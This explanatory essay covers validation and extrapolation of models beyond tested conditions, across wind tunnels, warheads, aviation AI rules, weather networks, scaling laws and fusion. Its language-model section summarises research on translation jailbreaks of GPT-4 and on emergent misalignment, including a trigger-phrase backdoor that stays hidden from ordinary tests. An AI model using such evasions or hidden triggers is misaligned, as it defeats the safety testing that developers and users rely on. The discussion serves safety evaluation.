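Checking the model at a tested condition is fairly straightforward. Suppose a program predicts the lift on a wing section tilted 4 degrees to the wind, and a wind tunnel supplies a measurement at 4 degrees. The difference between the simulated value $S$ and the measured value $D$ is the comparison error, $E = S - D$. Part of it may come from the measurement, part from solving the equations on a grid that is too coarse, and part from a small error in the angle itself. If these sources are independent, their standard uncertainties combine to

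$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_D^2 + u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2},$$

and the model error should lie roughly between $E - u_{\text{val}}$ and $E + u_{\text{val}}$. Say the program gives a lift coefficient of 0.80 and the tunnel 0.76, with uncertainties of 0.01 from the measurement, 0.01 from the grid and 0.02 from the angle. Then $E$ is 0.04 and $u_{\text{val}}$ is about 0.024, so the program probably overstates the lift by between 0.016 and 0.064. A sloppy experiment would widen this interval, which is why close agreement with a poor measurement proves little.

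The method comes from a fluid dynamics standard published by ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The interval applies only at 4 degrees. The standard places interpolation and extrapolation to other points outside its scope, describing them as "a matter of engineering judgment specific to each family of problems". A companion document combines comparisons at many points into one overall score, but it also requires a measurement at each point. In its March catalogue, ASME (2026) still listed no method for points without measurements.

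A model's validation domain is the range of conditions over which engineers have checked it against experiment. Accuracy varies even inside this domain. For example, formulas that assume a solid bends only slightly become less accurate as it bends further, according to *Simulation Predictions Within the Validation Domain*, an interview from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation. Outside the domain, model error soon becomes the largest unknown, because closure models and other simplifications may no longer hold, according to NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*.

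*Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression* (Peltier, Ghia and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned supplement to the ASME standard that would replace some of the judgement with calculation. The engineer fits one line through the upper limits of the model error at the tested points and another through the lower limits, giving more weight to the more precise comparisons with experiment. The two lines give an interval for the model error at the untested point, and the engineer widens this interval to allow for scatter about the lines and for numerical error.

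Suppose the model error is 0.01 at an angle of attack of 1 degree, 0.02 at 3 degrees, 0.03 at 5 and 0.04 at 7. A straight line through these points predicts an error of 0.035 at 6 degrees and 0.065 at 12. The figure for 6 degrees is believable. But at 12 degrees or a little more, many wings stall, as the air breaks away from the upper surface and the lift drops. A model that misses the stall could have an error several times the predicted 0.065, and the errors from 1 to 7 degrees would give no sign of this.

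Eça, Kerkvliet and Toxopeus (2025), in *Validation Tools for the Assessment of Modelling Errors*, tried the regression on a real wing section with measurements at nine angles from −1 to 9 degrees. They used six of the angles to estimate the model error at the other three, 0, 4 and 8 degrees, and compared the estimates with the measurements there. They did this with a turbulence model they knew was unsuitable for such slow flow, and again with a corrected version. The three withheld angles all lay between angles they had used, so the trial could check interpolation but not extrapolation.

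With one variable, an engineer can easily see whether a new condition lies between old ones, but real problems have many variables. If the tests cover the middle 90 per cent of the values that each variable takes in service, and the variables are independent, a new case falls within every tested range 59 per cent of the time with 5 variables and about 0.5 per cent of the time with 50.

### An antenna on a known aircraft

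Aircraft makers want to replace some flight tests with calculation, which they call certification by analysis. This requires predictive capability, which aerospace engineers define as using a model to predict the state of a system, including the uncertainties, "under conditions for which the computational model has not been validated". The calculation is needed only for conditions where the maker has no flight-test data.

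In July 2025 engineers from NASA, Boeing, Airbus and DLR, the German aerospace centre, set a shared exercise in doing this well. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group*, by Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, describes the exercise. It treats the Common Research Model, an airliner shape studied extensively in wind tunnels, as an aircraft already in service. The manufacturer wants to add an antenna on top of the fuselage, under a housing about 3 metres long, 1.2 metres wide and 33 centimetres high. Participants must work out whether the attachments can bear the force of the air.

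A flow simulation gives the pressure over the housing, from which the participants calculate the loads at nine attachment points. Each attachment's reserve factor is its strength divided by the load on it, and must be at least 1. Participants have to report the reserve factors with an estimate of the total uncertainty, and describe in detail how they made that estimate. The organisers care more about this description than about the numbers.

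The calculation covers about twenty flight conditions. In cruise, the aircraft flies at 35,000 feet and 85 per cent of the speed of sound, with varying lift and up to 5 degrees of sideslip, the sideways angle at which air meets the nose. Other conditions go up to the dive speed, well beyond normal operation. At sea level and 370 knots, the dynamic pressure, which sets the scale of the load, is 84 per cent higher than in cruise. At 30,000 feet the aircraft reaches 96 per cent of the speed of sound, where shock waves are stronger and harder to predict.

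The public wind-tunnel data are for the aircraft without the housing, and when the exercise began the organisers had no firm commitment to new measurements. A participant might therefore measure a program's error on a simple bump in a wind tunnel and then have to argue that this error applies to a bump on an aircraft. Bekemeyer and colleagues include this step among ten sources of uncertainty that participants should account for. They list eleven more that participants may leave out, some because good practice already deals with them and others because including them would make the exercise too large.

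A small change to a certified aircraft, such as adding an antenna housing, suits this kind of argument because earlier tests cover the rest of the aircraft. Engineers only have to calculate what the housing changes. If the program overstates the pressure on the fuselage by the same amount with and without the housing, the error cancels when they subtract one result from the other. It does not cancel where the housing creates a kind of flow that the original aircraft never had, such as a turbulent wake that shakes the tail. Even so, regulators have accepted flow calculations for large antennas since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8.

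The exercise is therefore easier than the problems it is meant to prepare for. Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that bird strikes, rather than steady air loads, usually determine how strong an antenna installation must be, and that manufacturers already have approved methods for the structural part. They also leave open how much confidence a regulator should demand. Participants are due to present their results in January 2027.

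### Warheads close to tested designs

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. In the 2000s its weapons laboratories designed a new one, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether comparing margins with uncertainties could help certify it without a nuclear test. The Council's committee answered that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead this way if its design were sufficiently "close" to designs they had tested. The laboratories would rely on records of past tests, simulation and experiments with no nuclear explosion.

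*QMU and the RRW Program*, the chapter on the new warhead in the National Academies' report, explains what it would mean for a new design to be close to tested ones. The archive holds about 1,200 tests, but only a small fraction bear directly on any one design. The laboratories would have to show that the new design resembled successful ones in the ways that matter, and fill any gaps in knowledge with new experiments. The committee much preferred a design between two tested ones to one beyond them.

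It also insisted that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, because performance can collapse suddenly at what weapons designers call a cliff. Adding plutonium to the first stage of a warhead, for example, moves the design away from one cliff by making the first stage more likely to release enough energy to set off the second. But it may also move the design towards another cliff by making a nuclear explosion more likely if an accident sets off the surrounding explosive at a single point.

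The committee admitted that the laboratories had no accepted measure of closeness and that it could not offer a credible one itself. As a possible starting point it mentioned statistical measures such as the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how quantities vary together. Suppose past designs differ in two quantities, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9, so that designs high in one are usually high in the other. The distance of a new design $(x, y)$ from the average is

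$$d = \sqrt{\frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

A design that is 2 above average in both quantities is at a distance of 2.1. A design that is 2 above in one and 2 below in the other is at 8.9, because hardly any past designs combined the quantities that way, even though each value is equally familiar on its own. However, a design 2 below average in both is also at 2.1, even if behaviour changes abruptly in that direction. The formula also works only after someone has picked the quantities that matter.

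The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, another chapter of the same report, describes this as a general weakness of simulation. Only a comparison with experiment can reveal model error, and engineers need expert judgement to say whether the next problem resembles the previous ones, however many comparisons they have made. Congress stopped funding the warhead and the programme ended in 2009, so nobody had to decide whether this design was close enough.

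### Aviation rules for neural networks

Aviation regulators now want something like a validation domain for neural networks, called an operational design domain. This is the stated set of conditions in which developers intend a system, or its machine-learning part, to work. For a collision-avoidance network, it might include ranges for altitude, climb rate and the time until two aircraft are closest. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects developers to test the whole domain, using data in about the proportions expected in service.

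Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that this doesn't work for a neural network, because every input exercises all the units to some degree, so a single test can score 100 per cent. Testers have to count conditions instead.

In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) divided the inputs to VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend, into boxes. They used 100 steps of 30 feet for the height difference between two aircraft, 32 steps for each aircraft's climb rate, and 60 steps of one second for the time to closest approach. That makes 6,144,000 boxes, before counting the fifth input, the system's previous advice.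 The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations, so more than two-thirds of the boxes would be empty even if no two rows fell in the same box.

Stefani and colleagues cut the space by roughly 60 per cent by removing boxes that are physically impossible or harmless, such as those where the aircraft are far apart in height with only a few seconds left. They count a box as covered when at least one data point falls in it, but acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct behaviour there. For a small network, a formal proof like those for ACAS Xu could cover every point in a box.

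The proportions need a separate check. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), the same group compares the expected distribution $P$ of each variable with its distribution $Q$ in the data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The score is zero when the dataset's distribution matches the expected one. If half of all real encounters happen in cruise and half in a climb, a dataset split 70 to 30 scores 0.087, and one split 90 to 10 scores 0.51. EASA sets no limit, so the researchers suggest calling a score below 0.05 excellent and treating 0.5 or more as a failure. The expected distribution may also be uncertain. It should come from real flights if possible, but developers without such data may have to use simulations, a plausible assumption or expert opinion.

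Most of the rules are still being prepared. In 2025, EASA opened consultation on its first AI proposal, which covers systems that learn from data and assist people or work alongside them. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to different branches of aviation, and intends to add generative AI, which includes language models, later. EASA (2026) has also drafted technical guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on operations with no human present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

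Industry committees in Europe and the United States are writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) summarises the 2025 draft, which applies only to frozen models trained by supervised learning, meaning on examples labelled with the right answer. The draft excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B, where a failure could kill people. The committees received about 1,800 comments in their first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European committee's page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

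Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the US regulator, is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to evidence about the finished model. The FAA has preferred to learn from individual applications, beginning with a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes, which the pilot can ignore. In June it released *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on work from 2021 to 2024 and concludes that aviation still needs new standards and certification processes for AI. A July report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), develops a safety argument for a system that lines aircraft up with the runway. The draft standard could not be used for this system because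 the system is at level A.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A list of ranges may not capture what makes two conditions alike. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* using FourCastNet, an early example of the neural networks that weather services now use alongside physics-based programs. FourCastNet predicts the state of the whole atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state, and repeats this step to make longer forecasts.

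The researchers trained their networks on weather records from 1979 to 2015. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In these records, a pressure below 988 hectopascals corresponds roughly to a tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above, and a pressure below 970 to Category 5, the strongest. They trained five networks with different seeds on each of five training sets, making 25 in all. They tested these on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, starting each forecast from 51 slightly different states of the atmosphere.

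| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, but no strong tropical storms | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong storms | All samples with tropical pressure below 988, also a quarter of the total | Far too weak |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | Such samples in that ocean only | Much better there than with no strong storms at all |
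| No strong North Atlantic storms | Such samples in that ocean only | Much better there than with no strong storms at all |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how large the failure was. Its winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day. Almost all forecasts from the networks trained on full or randomly thinned data reached Category 5, but about a day late. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened and then slowly regained strength, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. When the researchers started these networks from storms stronger than any in the training data, the predicted storms weakened towards the range in that data.

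A forecaster would have seen a plausible moderate hurricane in such a forecast, with no sign that it was wrong. The usual scores did not reveal the problem either, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, cyclone paths and storms of Categories 1 and 2. The comparison with the randomly thinned set shows that losing a quarter of the data did not cause the failure.

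The networks had trained on many storms with pressures below 988, because such storms are common outside the tropics. But those storms get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Low pressure is also a much more reliable sign of strong winds in the tropics. Examples from another ocean were far more useful. The networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as the fully trained ones on 3 of the 13 test storms there, and many of their other forecasts also reached Category 5.

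The forecasts improved when the training storms worked in the same way as the test storms. Neither pressure nor location is enough to identify such storms. A winter storm off Iceland can have nearly the same pressure as a Category 5 hurricane but works differently, while a Pacific typhoon works in the same way as an Atlantic hurricane despite the distance between them. The networks had not simply learned the physics, however, since even those trained on the full set failed to reproduce the balance between wind and pressure around real cyclones.

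Sun and colleagues tested only one network design and one kind of extreme weather, partly because each training run took about a week on four processors. They expect other weather networks to fail similarly, since developers train them in much the same way, but they call this speculation. Some other kinds of extreme weather may be easier to learn from weaker examples.

### Closeness for language models

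Weather can be described by coordinates such as pressure, temperature and latitude, but there are no agreed coordinates for prompts. Developers can use a neural network to turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. However, the distances between prompts then depend on which network the developers choose, and two prompts with the same meaning may still lead to different behaviour.

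In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little text on the internet, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. For 79 per cent of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful reply in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1 per cent in English. A tester who treated prompts with the same meaning as equivalent would have declared the Zulu versions safe after testing only the English ones.

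Staying between tested points also stops being a useful rule. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that in data with more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never lies inside the region that the training examples enclose. Hardly any prompt will therefore lie inside that region. Networks still handle many new examples well, so lying outside it is not by itself a sign of danger.

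Developers often release a slightly altered version of a model they have already tested, so they face the same question about models as about prompts. The old evidence would carry over in a strict sense if, for every prompt and every partial reply, the new model gave each possible next token at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that the old one did. A dangerous reply of up to $T$ tokens could then be at most $e^{\varepsilon T}$ times as likely as before. For replies of 500 tokens, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 limits the increase to a factor of 1.65, while an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows a factor of 148. Even the smaller $\varepsilon$ would be useful only if someone could establish it for every prompt, which nobody can do by testing.

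A small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to that training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on new examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests, each with a reply containing a security flaw that the reply did not mention. They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

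Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as on the code itself. Betley and colleagues found weaker effects in most of the other models they tried, so the result does not mean that fine-tuning on a narrow task always changes a model's behaviour on other tasks.

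The experiment shows how a comparison of two models can mislead. In one variant, the training examples had flawed code only when the request contained a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model often gave malicious answers to unrelated questions when they included the phrase, but almost never otherwise. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have found it very close to the original model.

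Comparing the weights would not have settled the matter either. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same broad effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, among other things. In one case they changed a single layer of a model with 14 billion weights, using an adjustment defined by about 20,000 numbers. The resulting weights were extremely close to the original ones.

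It might be better to measure what happens inside the network. Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that certain internal patterns were more active in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o, including one associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour. This resembles the cyclone result because flawed code and malicious advice seem to share a mechanism, even though their subjects are different. But the researchers identified the pattern after they knew about the failure, and a developer would need to know beforehand which patterns to compare.

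A developer who had changed only a model's programming data would naturally repeat the programming tests. Those might reveal the flawed code, but not the answers about enslaving humans. The earlier model's results therefore cannot replace new tests of the altered model, even on subjects that the change did not touch. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, certification under EASA's guidance does not carry over automatically even after a much smaller change, such as moving a certified network to different hardware. The developer must work out which evidence to renew. Rerunning automated tests on a new language model is easy compared with exploding a new warhead, but repeating several weeks of probing by human experts after every update is much harder, so developers will be most tempted to reuse that part of the evidence.

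## When small-scale tests predict full-scale behaviour

Engineers who cannot safely test a full-size machine often test a small copy. For some systems they can show in advance that the copy will behave like the original, even though they cannot calculate what either will do.

Air flowing past a wing is such a system. Suppose an engineer measures every length as a multiple of the wing's chord $L$, its width from front to back, and every speed as a multiple of the aircraft's speed $U$. With time and pressure rescaled to match, the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid of constant density become

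$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \frac{1}{Re}\nabla^2 u, \qquad Re = \frac{\rho U L}{\mu},$$

where $\rho$ is the fluid's density and $\mu$ its viscosity. Size, speed and the choice of fluid now appear only in $Re$, the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's tendency to keep moving with the friction that slows it. The number is dimensionless, meaning that it has no units. Two wings of the same shape, at the same angle and with the same Reynolds number, obey identical equations. The engineer can therefore measure the average forces on the small wing and convert them to forces on the large one.

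A wing with a chord of 4 metres, landing at 70 metres per second, has a Reynolds number of about 19 million. A one-twentieth-scale model at the same speed in the same air has a Reynolds number of about 0.9 million, so the air may break away from its surface at a different angle of attack. Matching the full-scale Reynolds number by speed alone would require 1,400 metres per second. But that would raise another dimensionless number, the Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound), from the real wing's 0.2 to 4, and shock waves would surround the model.

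Some wind tunnels make up for the factor of twenty by using cold nitrogen under pressure. At five atmospheres, the gas is five times as dense. Cooling it to about −160 °C makes it denser still and less viscous, and also lowers the speed of sound, so the tunnel reaches a given Mach number at a lower speed. Overall, the cooling raises the Reynolds number roughly fourfold. NASA's National Transonic Facility in Virginia and the European Transonic Windtunnel in Cologne both use this method. However, at the same Mach number, five times the pressure also puts five times the force on the model, which can bend its wings out of shape.

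*A Perspective on the State of Aerospace Computational Fluid Dynamics Technology* (Mani and Dorgan, 2023) reports that wind tunnels typically cannot reach the Reynolds numbers of full-size flight. The tunnel walls and the support that holds the model also disturb the air. Engineers often use flow simulations to correct for all these effects, so the measurements they use to check a simulation may depend partly on another simulation.

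### Reactor accidents at several sizes

A cooling accident involves too many dimensionless numbers for a small rig to match them all. Designers commonly keep the plant's water, pressure, height and power per litre, and shrink only the widths. The LSTF rig in Japan had the full height of a power plant's cooling system but 1/48 of its volume. Its widths were therefore smaller by a factor of about 7, the square root of 48, and each litre of water touched about seven times as much metal wall as in the plant. Hot walls heat the water during an accident, so such a rig exaggerates their effect.

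Engineers use separate-effect tests to study one process at a time, such as how strongly rising steam holds back falling water. Integral tests, like those on Semiscale, reproduce the whole cooling system. In a counterpart test, teams repeat the same accident on rigs of different sizes, with conditions matched as closely as possible. Around 1990 they did this for a small pipe break on LOBI (1/712 of a plant's volume) and SPES (1/427) in Italy, BETHSY (1/100) in France and LSTF (1/48). An effect that appears at all four sizes is more likely to appear in the plant, though the plant still has 48 times the volume of the largest rig.

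D'Auria and Galassi estimate that the experimental record contains a few thousand integral tests, some measuring about 1,000 quantities, and tens of thousands of simpler tests. About a dozen independent computer programs draw on this record, and checking each program took several hundred person-years.

Specialists still disagree about how to extrapolate from tests to full size. Some derive the dimensionless numbers from the conservation laws, rank them by importance and rely on tests that match the leading ones, although this leaves some numbers unmatched. Others trust a computer program that has reproduced tests at several sizes without any change to its closure models, but developers fitted those models mostly to small rigs.

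Tests on small rigs can mispredict how a full-size reactor behaves. In the 1980s German engineers built UPTF, a rig in Mannheim with a full-size reactor vessel and injected steam and water in place of the core. Tests in smaller rigs had suggested that steam would hold back the emergency water fairly evenly all round the vessel. In UPTF, steam swept out much of the water that entered near the break, but water that entered farther away ran down the other side and reached the bottom. Cooling worked better at full size than the small tests had implied, because the wider vessel allowed a flow pattern that hardly appeared in the narrow ones.

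### A power law for fusion

Fusion researchers have had to extrapolate further with less theory. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot, electrically charged gas, called a plasma, in a magnetic field. ITER, under construction in France, is much bigger than any tokamak before it. Its performance depends on the energy confinement time $\tau_E$, the heat energy in the plasma divided by the power needed to keep it hot. Most of the heat escapes through turbulence, which the designers could not calculate reliably, so they collected results from smaller machines and fitted a power law:

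$$\tau_E = 0.0562\; I^{0.93} B^{0.15} n^{0.41} P^{-0.69} R^{1.97} \varepsilon^{0.58} \kappa^{0.78} M^{0.19}.$$

Here $I$ is the plasma current in millions of amperes, $B$ the magnetic field in teslas, $n$ the density in units of $10^{19}$ particles per cubic metre, $P$ the heating power in megawatts and $R$ the radius of the ring in metres. The last three factors describe the plasma's thickness relative to that radius, its elongation and the mass of its fuel ions. For ITER, the values in the order above are about 15, 5.3, 10.3, 87, 6.2, 0.32, 1.7 and 2.5, and the formula gives 3.6 seconds. JET in England, one of the largest machines in the data, had a radius of about 3 metres.

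The formula, known as IPB98(y,2), differs from the data it was fitted to by about 15 per cent on average. For a slightly different ITER scenario, *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* predicts 3.7 seconds, with a 95 per cent interval of 28 per cent either way, or roughly 2.7 to 4.7 seconds. Such an interval allows for scatter around a power law and uncertainty in its exponents, but not for a change in how the plasma behaves.

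In 1975 Soviet engineers made a preliminary study of a large tokamak called T-20. *Reflections on T20 preliminary study 1975* (2017) points out that nobody then knew that strong heating makes confinement worse, or that the density has a limit. Nobody had yet discovered H-mode, a state in which a barrier forms at the plasma's edge and confinement roughly doubles. *Scalings for Tokamak Energy Confinement* (1990) fitted a power law to plasmas without the barrier. In H-mode plasmas from two machines, the measured confinement times were 2.3 and 2.1 times the law's predictions. A different kind of formula fitted nearly as well and gave about the same prediction for ITER, but neither formula could have predicted the barrier.

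In 2020, researchers revised IPB98(y,2), the scaling law for energy confinement time in H-mode plasmas, using newer data that included results from machines with metal walls like ITER's. *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*, by Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, presents the analysis. The new law has a considerably weaker dependence on machine size, as *Confinement scaling with machine size* reports. For a representative ITER scenario, it predicts a confinement time of 3.07 ± 0.46 seconds, about 15 per cent less than the old formula's prediction. The new value falls within the old formula's uncertainty interval.

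Critics object to how the original formula combined its data. Several quantities in the old database tended to rise and fall together, which makes it hard for a regression to separate their effects. *Analysis of the Updated ITPA Global H-Mode Confinement Database* attributes the formula's fairly strong dependence on density mainly to data from older machines with rounder plasmas and from JET when it still had carbon walls. Sips, Schweinzer and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of the baseline scenario at q95 ~ 3 for ITER*, kept only steady plasmas resembling ITER's planned operation and found significant departures from the formula. Confinement improved more at low collision rates and high plasma pressure than the formula implies. *On the extrapolation to ITER of discharges in present tokamaks* likewise finds that raising the pressure strongly reduces confinement under IPB98(y,2) but has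 little effect under the other laws it compares.

Physicists also use methods other than regression. *Determination of the Dynamic ITER Energy Confinement Time Scalings* (2014) lists two, one based on dimensionless numbers and one on models of heat transport. The dimensionless method resembles a wind-tunnel test. Existing tokamaks can match ITER's collision rate and its pressure relative to the magnetic field, but not the width of the particles' spiral paths relative to the machine. That leaves one number to extrapolate, and theory suggests how confinement should vary with it. ITER has yet to produce a plasma, so nobody knows which prediction is right.

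### Extrapolating the loss of a language model

The largest AI models are too expensive to train repeatedly, so developers train small ones, fit a curve to the results and extend it, much as ITER's designers did. The quantity they predict best is the loss. For a language model, this is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next token, also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

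Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, reported in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation spent on training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, it gives $1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58$. Multiply both by 70, which takes about 4,900 times as much computation, and it gives $1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94$. The typical probability of the correct token rises from about 7.6 to 14.4 per cent.

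The constant 1.69 represents a floor that no amount of training would lower. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they recovered from the original charts and got a floor of 1.82. At the larger size above, the two versions' predictions differ by about 0.04. If weights and data both grow by another factor of 100, the difference is about 0.10.

Extrapolating from small tests has nevertheless worked well across large differences in scale. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a forecast of the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. No fusion forecast has had a comparable test.

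The curve depends on the training method and the data, which developers keep changing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They compared models on a set of fairly easy benchmarks because the training data varied, which ruled out comparing loss. Their largest runs were tiny by industry standards. This matters because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, some improvements help large models a great deal but barely help small ones, or even harm them. A developer who tested such an improvement only on small models might wrongly discard it, or badly underestimate the next large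 model's performance.

### From loss to abilities

A safety case needs to predict what a model can do, but loss is an average over many kinds of text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gradually improves so that its chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 per cent.

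That explanation helps forecasters, who can follow the steady rise in token accuracy instead of waiting for whole answers to be correct. It is less reassuring about safety, because an attack on a computer network also succeeds only if every step works, so the jump in the score would correspond to a real jump in danger. Token accuracy can also be hard to measure for such attacks, because a tester needs a correct answer to compare with, and a difficult attack may have many possible solutions, none of them written down.

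Forecasts for particular tasks have had mixed success. Akshita Bhagia and colleagues (2024) used small models, trained with about 1 per cent of the computation of two larger ones, to predict the larger models' accuracy. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks, but off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes, such as measuring the loss on a different dataset, could completely alter the trend.

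Training after the first stage, called pretraining, weakens the connection further. Most of today's models learn to predict text in pretraining and then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about equal. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning.

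A high loss does not prove that a model is weak. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot this trick but might miss a subtler one.

### The break in the loss trend in 2026

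*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's own record of pretraining loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the models had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki also proposes that AI developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on how far they go before they can monitor their models better.

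METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Extending the first line from February would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 by November. The fall on the second line was about 0.12, which would have taken about five years at the earlier rate.

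Observers disagree about the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He thinks the acceleration is probably real, but reports doubts about the measurements because OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall could be a temporary recovery. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. Unlike a chart against time, this would help show whether OpenAI was using more computation or getting more from it.

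The explanation matters for forecasting the next model. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, about eight months at four times that rate and a little over three months at ten times. If the recent fall was a one-off recovery, it could take longer than eight months.

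A safety case that relies on such a trend implicitly assumes that whatever produced the old points will also produce the next one. The scatter around the old line is not evidence for or against this. If a developer had used the pre-February rate to set a one-year allowance for pretraining, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched for prompts and tools, the allowance would have run out in about seven weeks at the new rate. The test results in the case would still have been correct, but they would no longer have supported a claim about the next model. A developer who extrapolates should therefore state in advance what measurement would invalidate the case, and check for it often enough to act.

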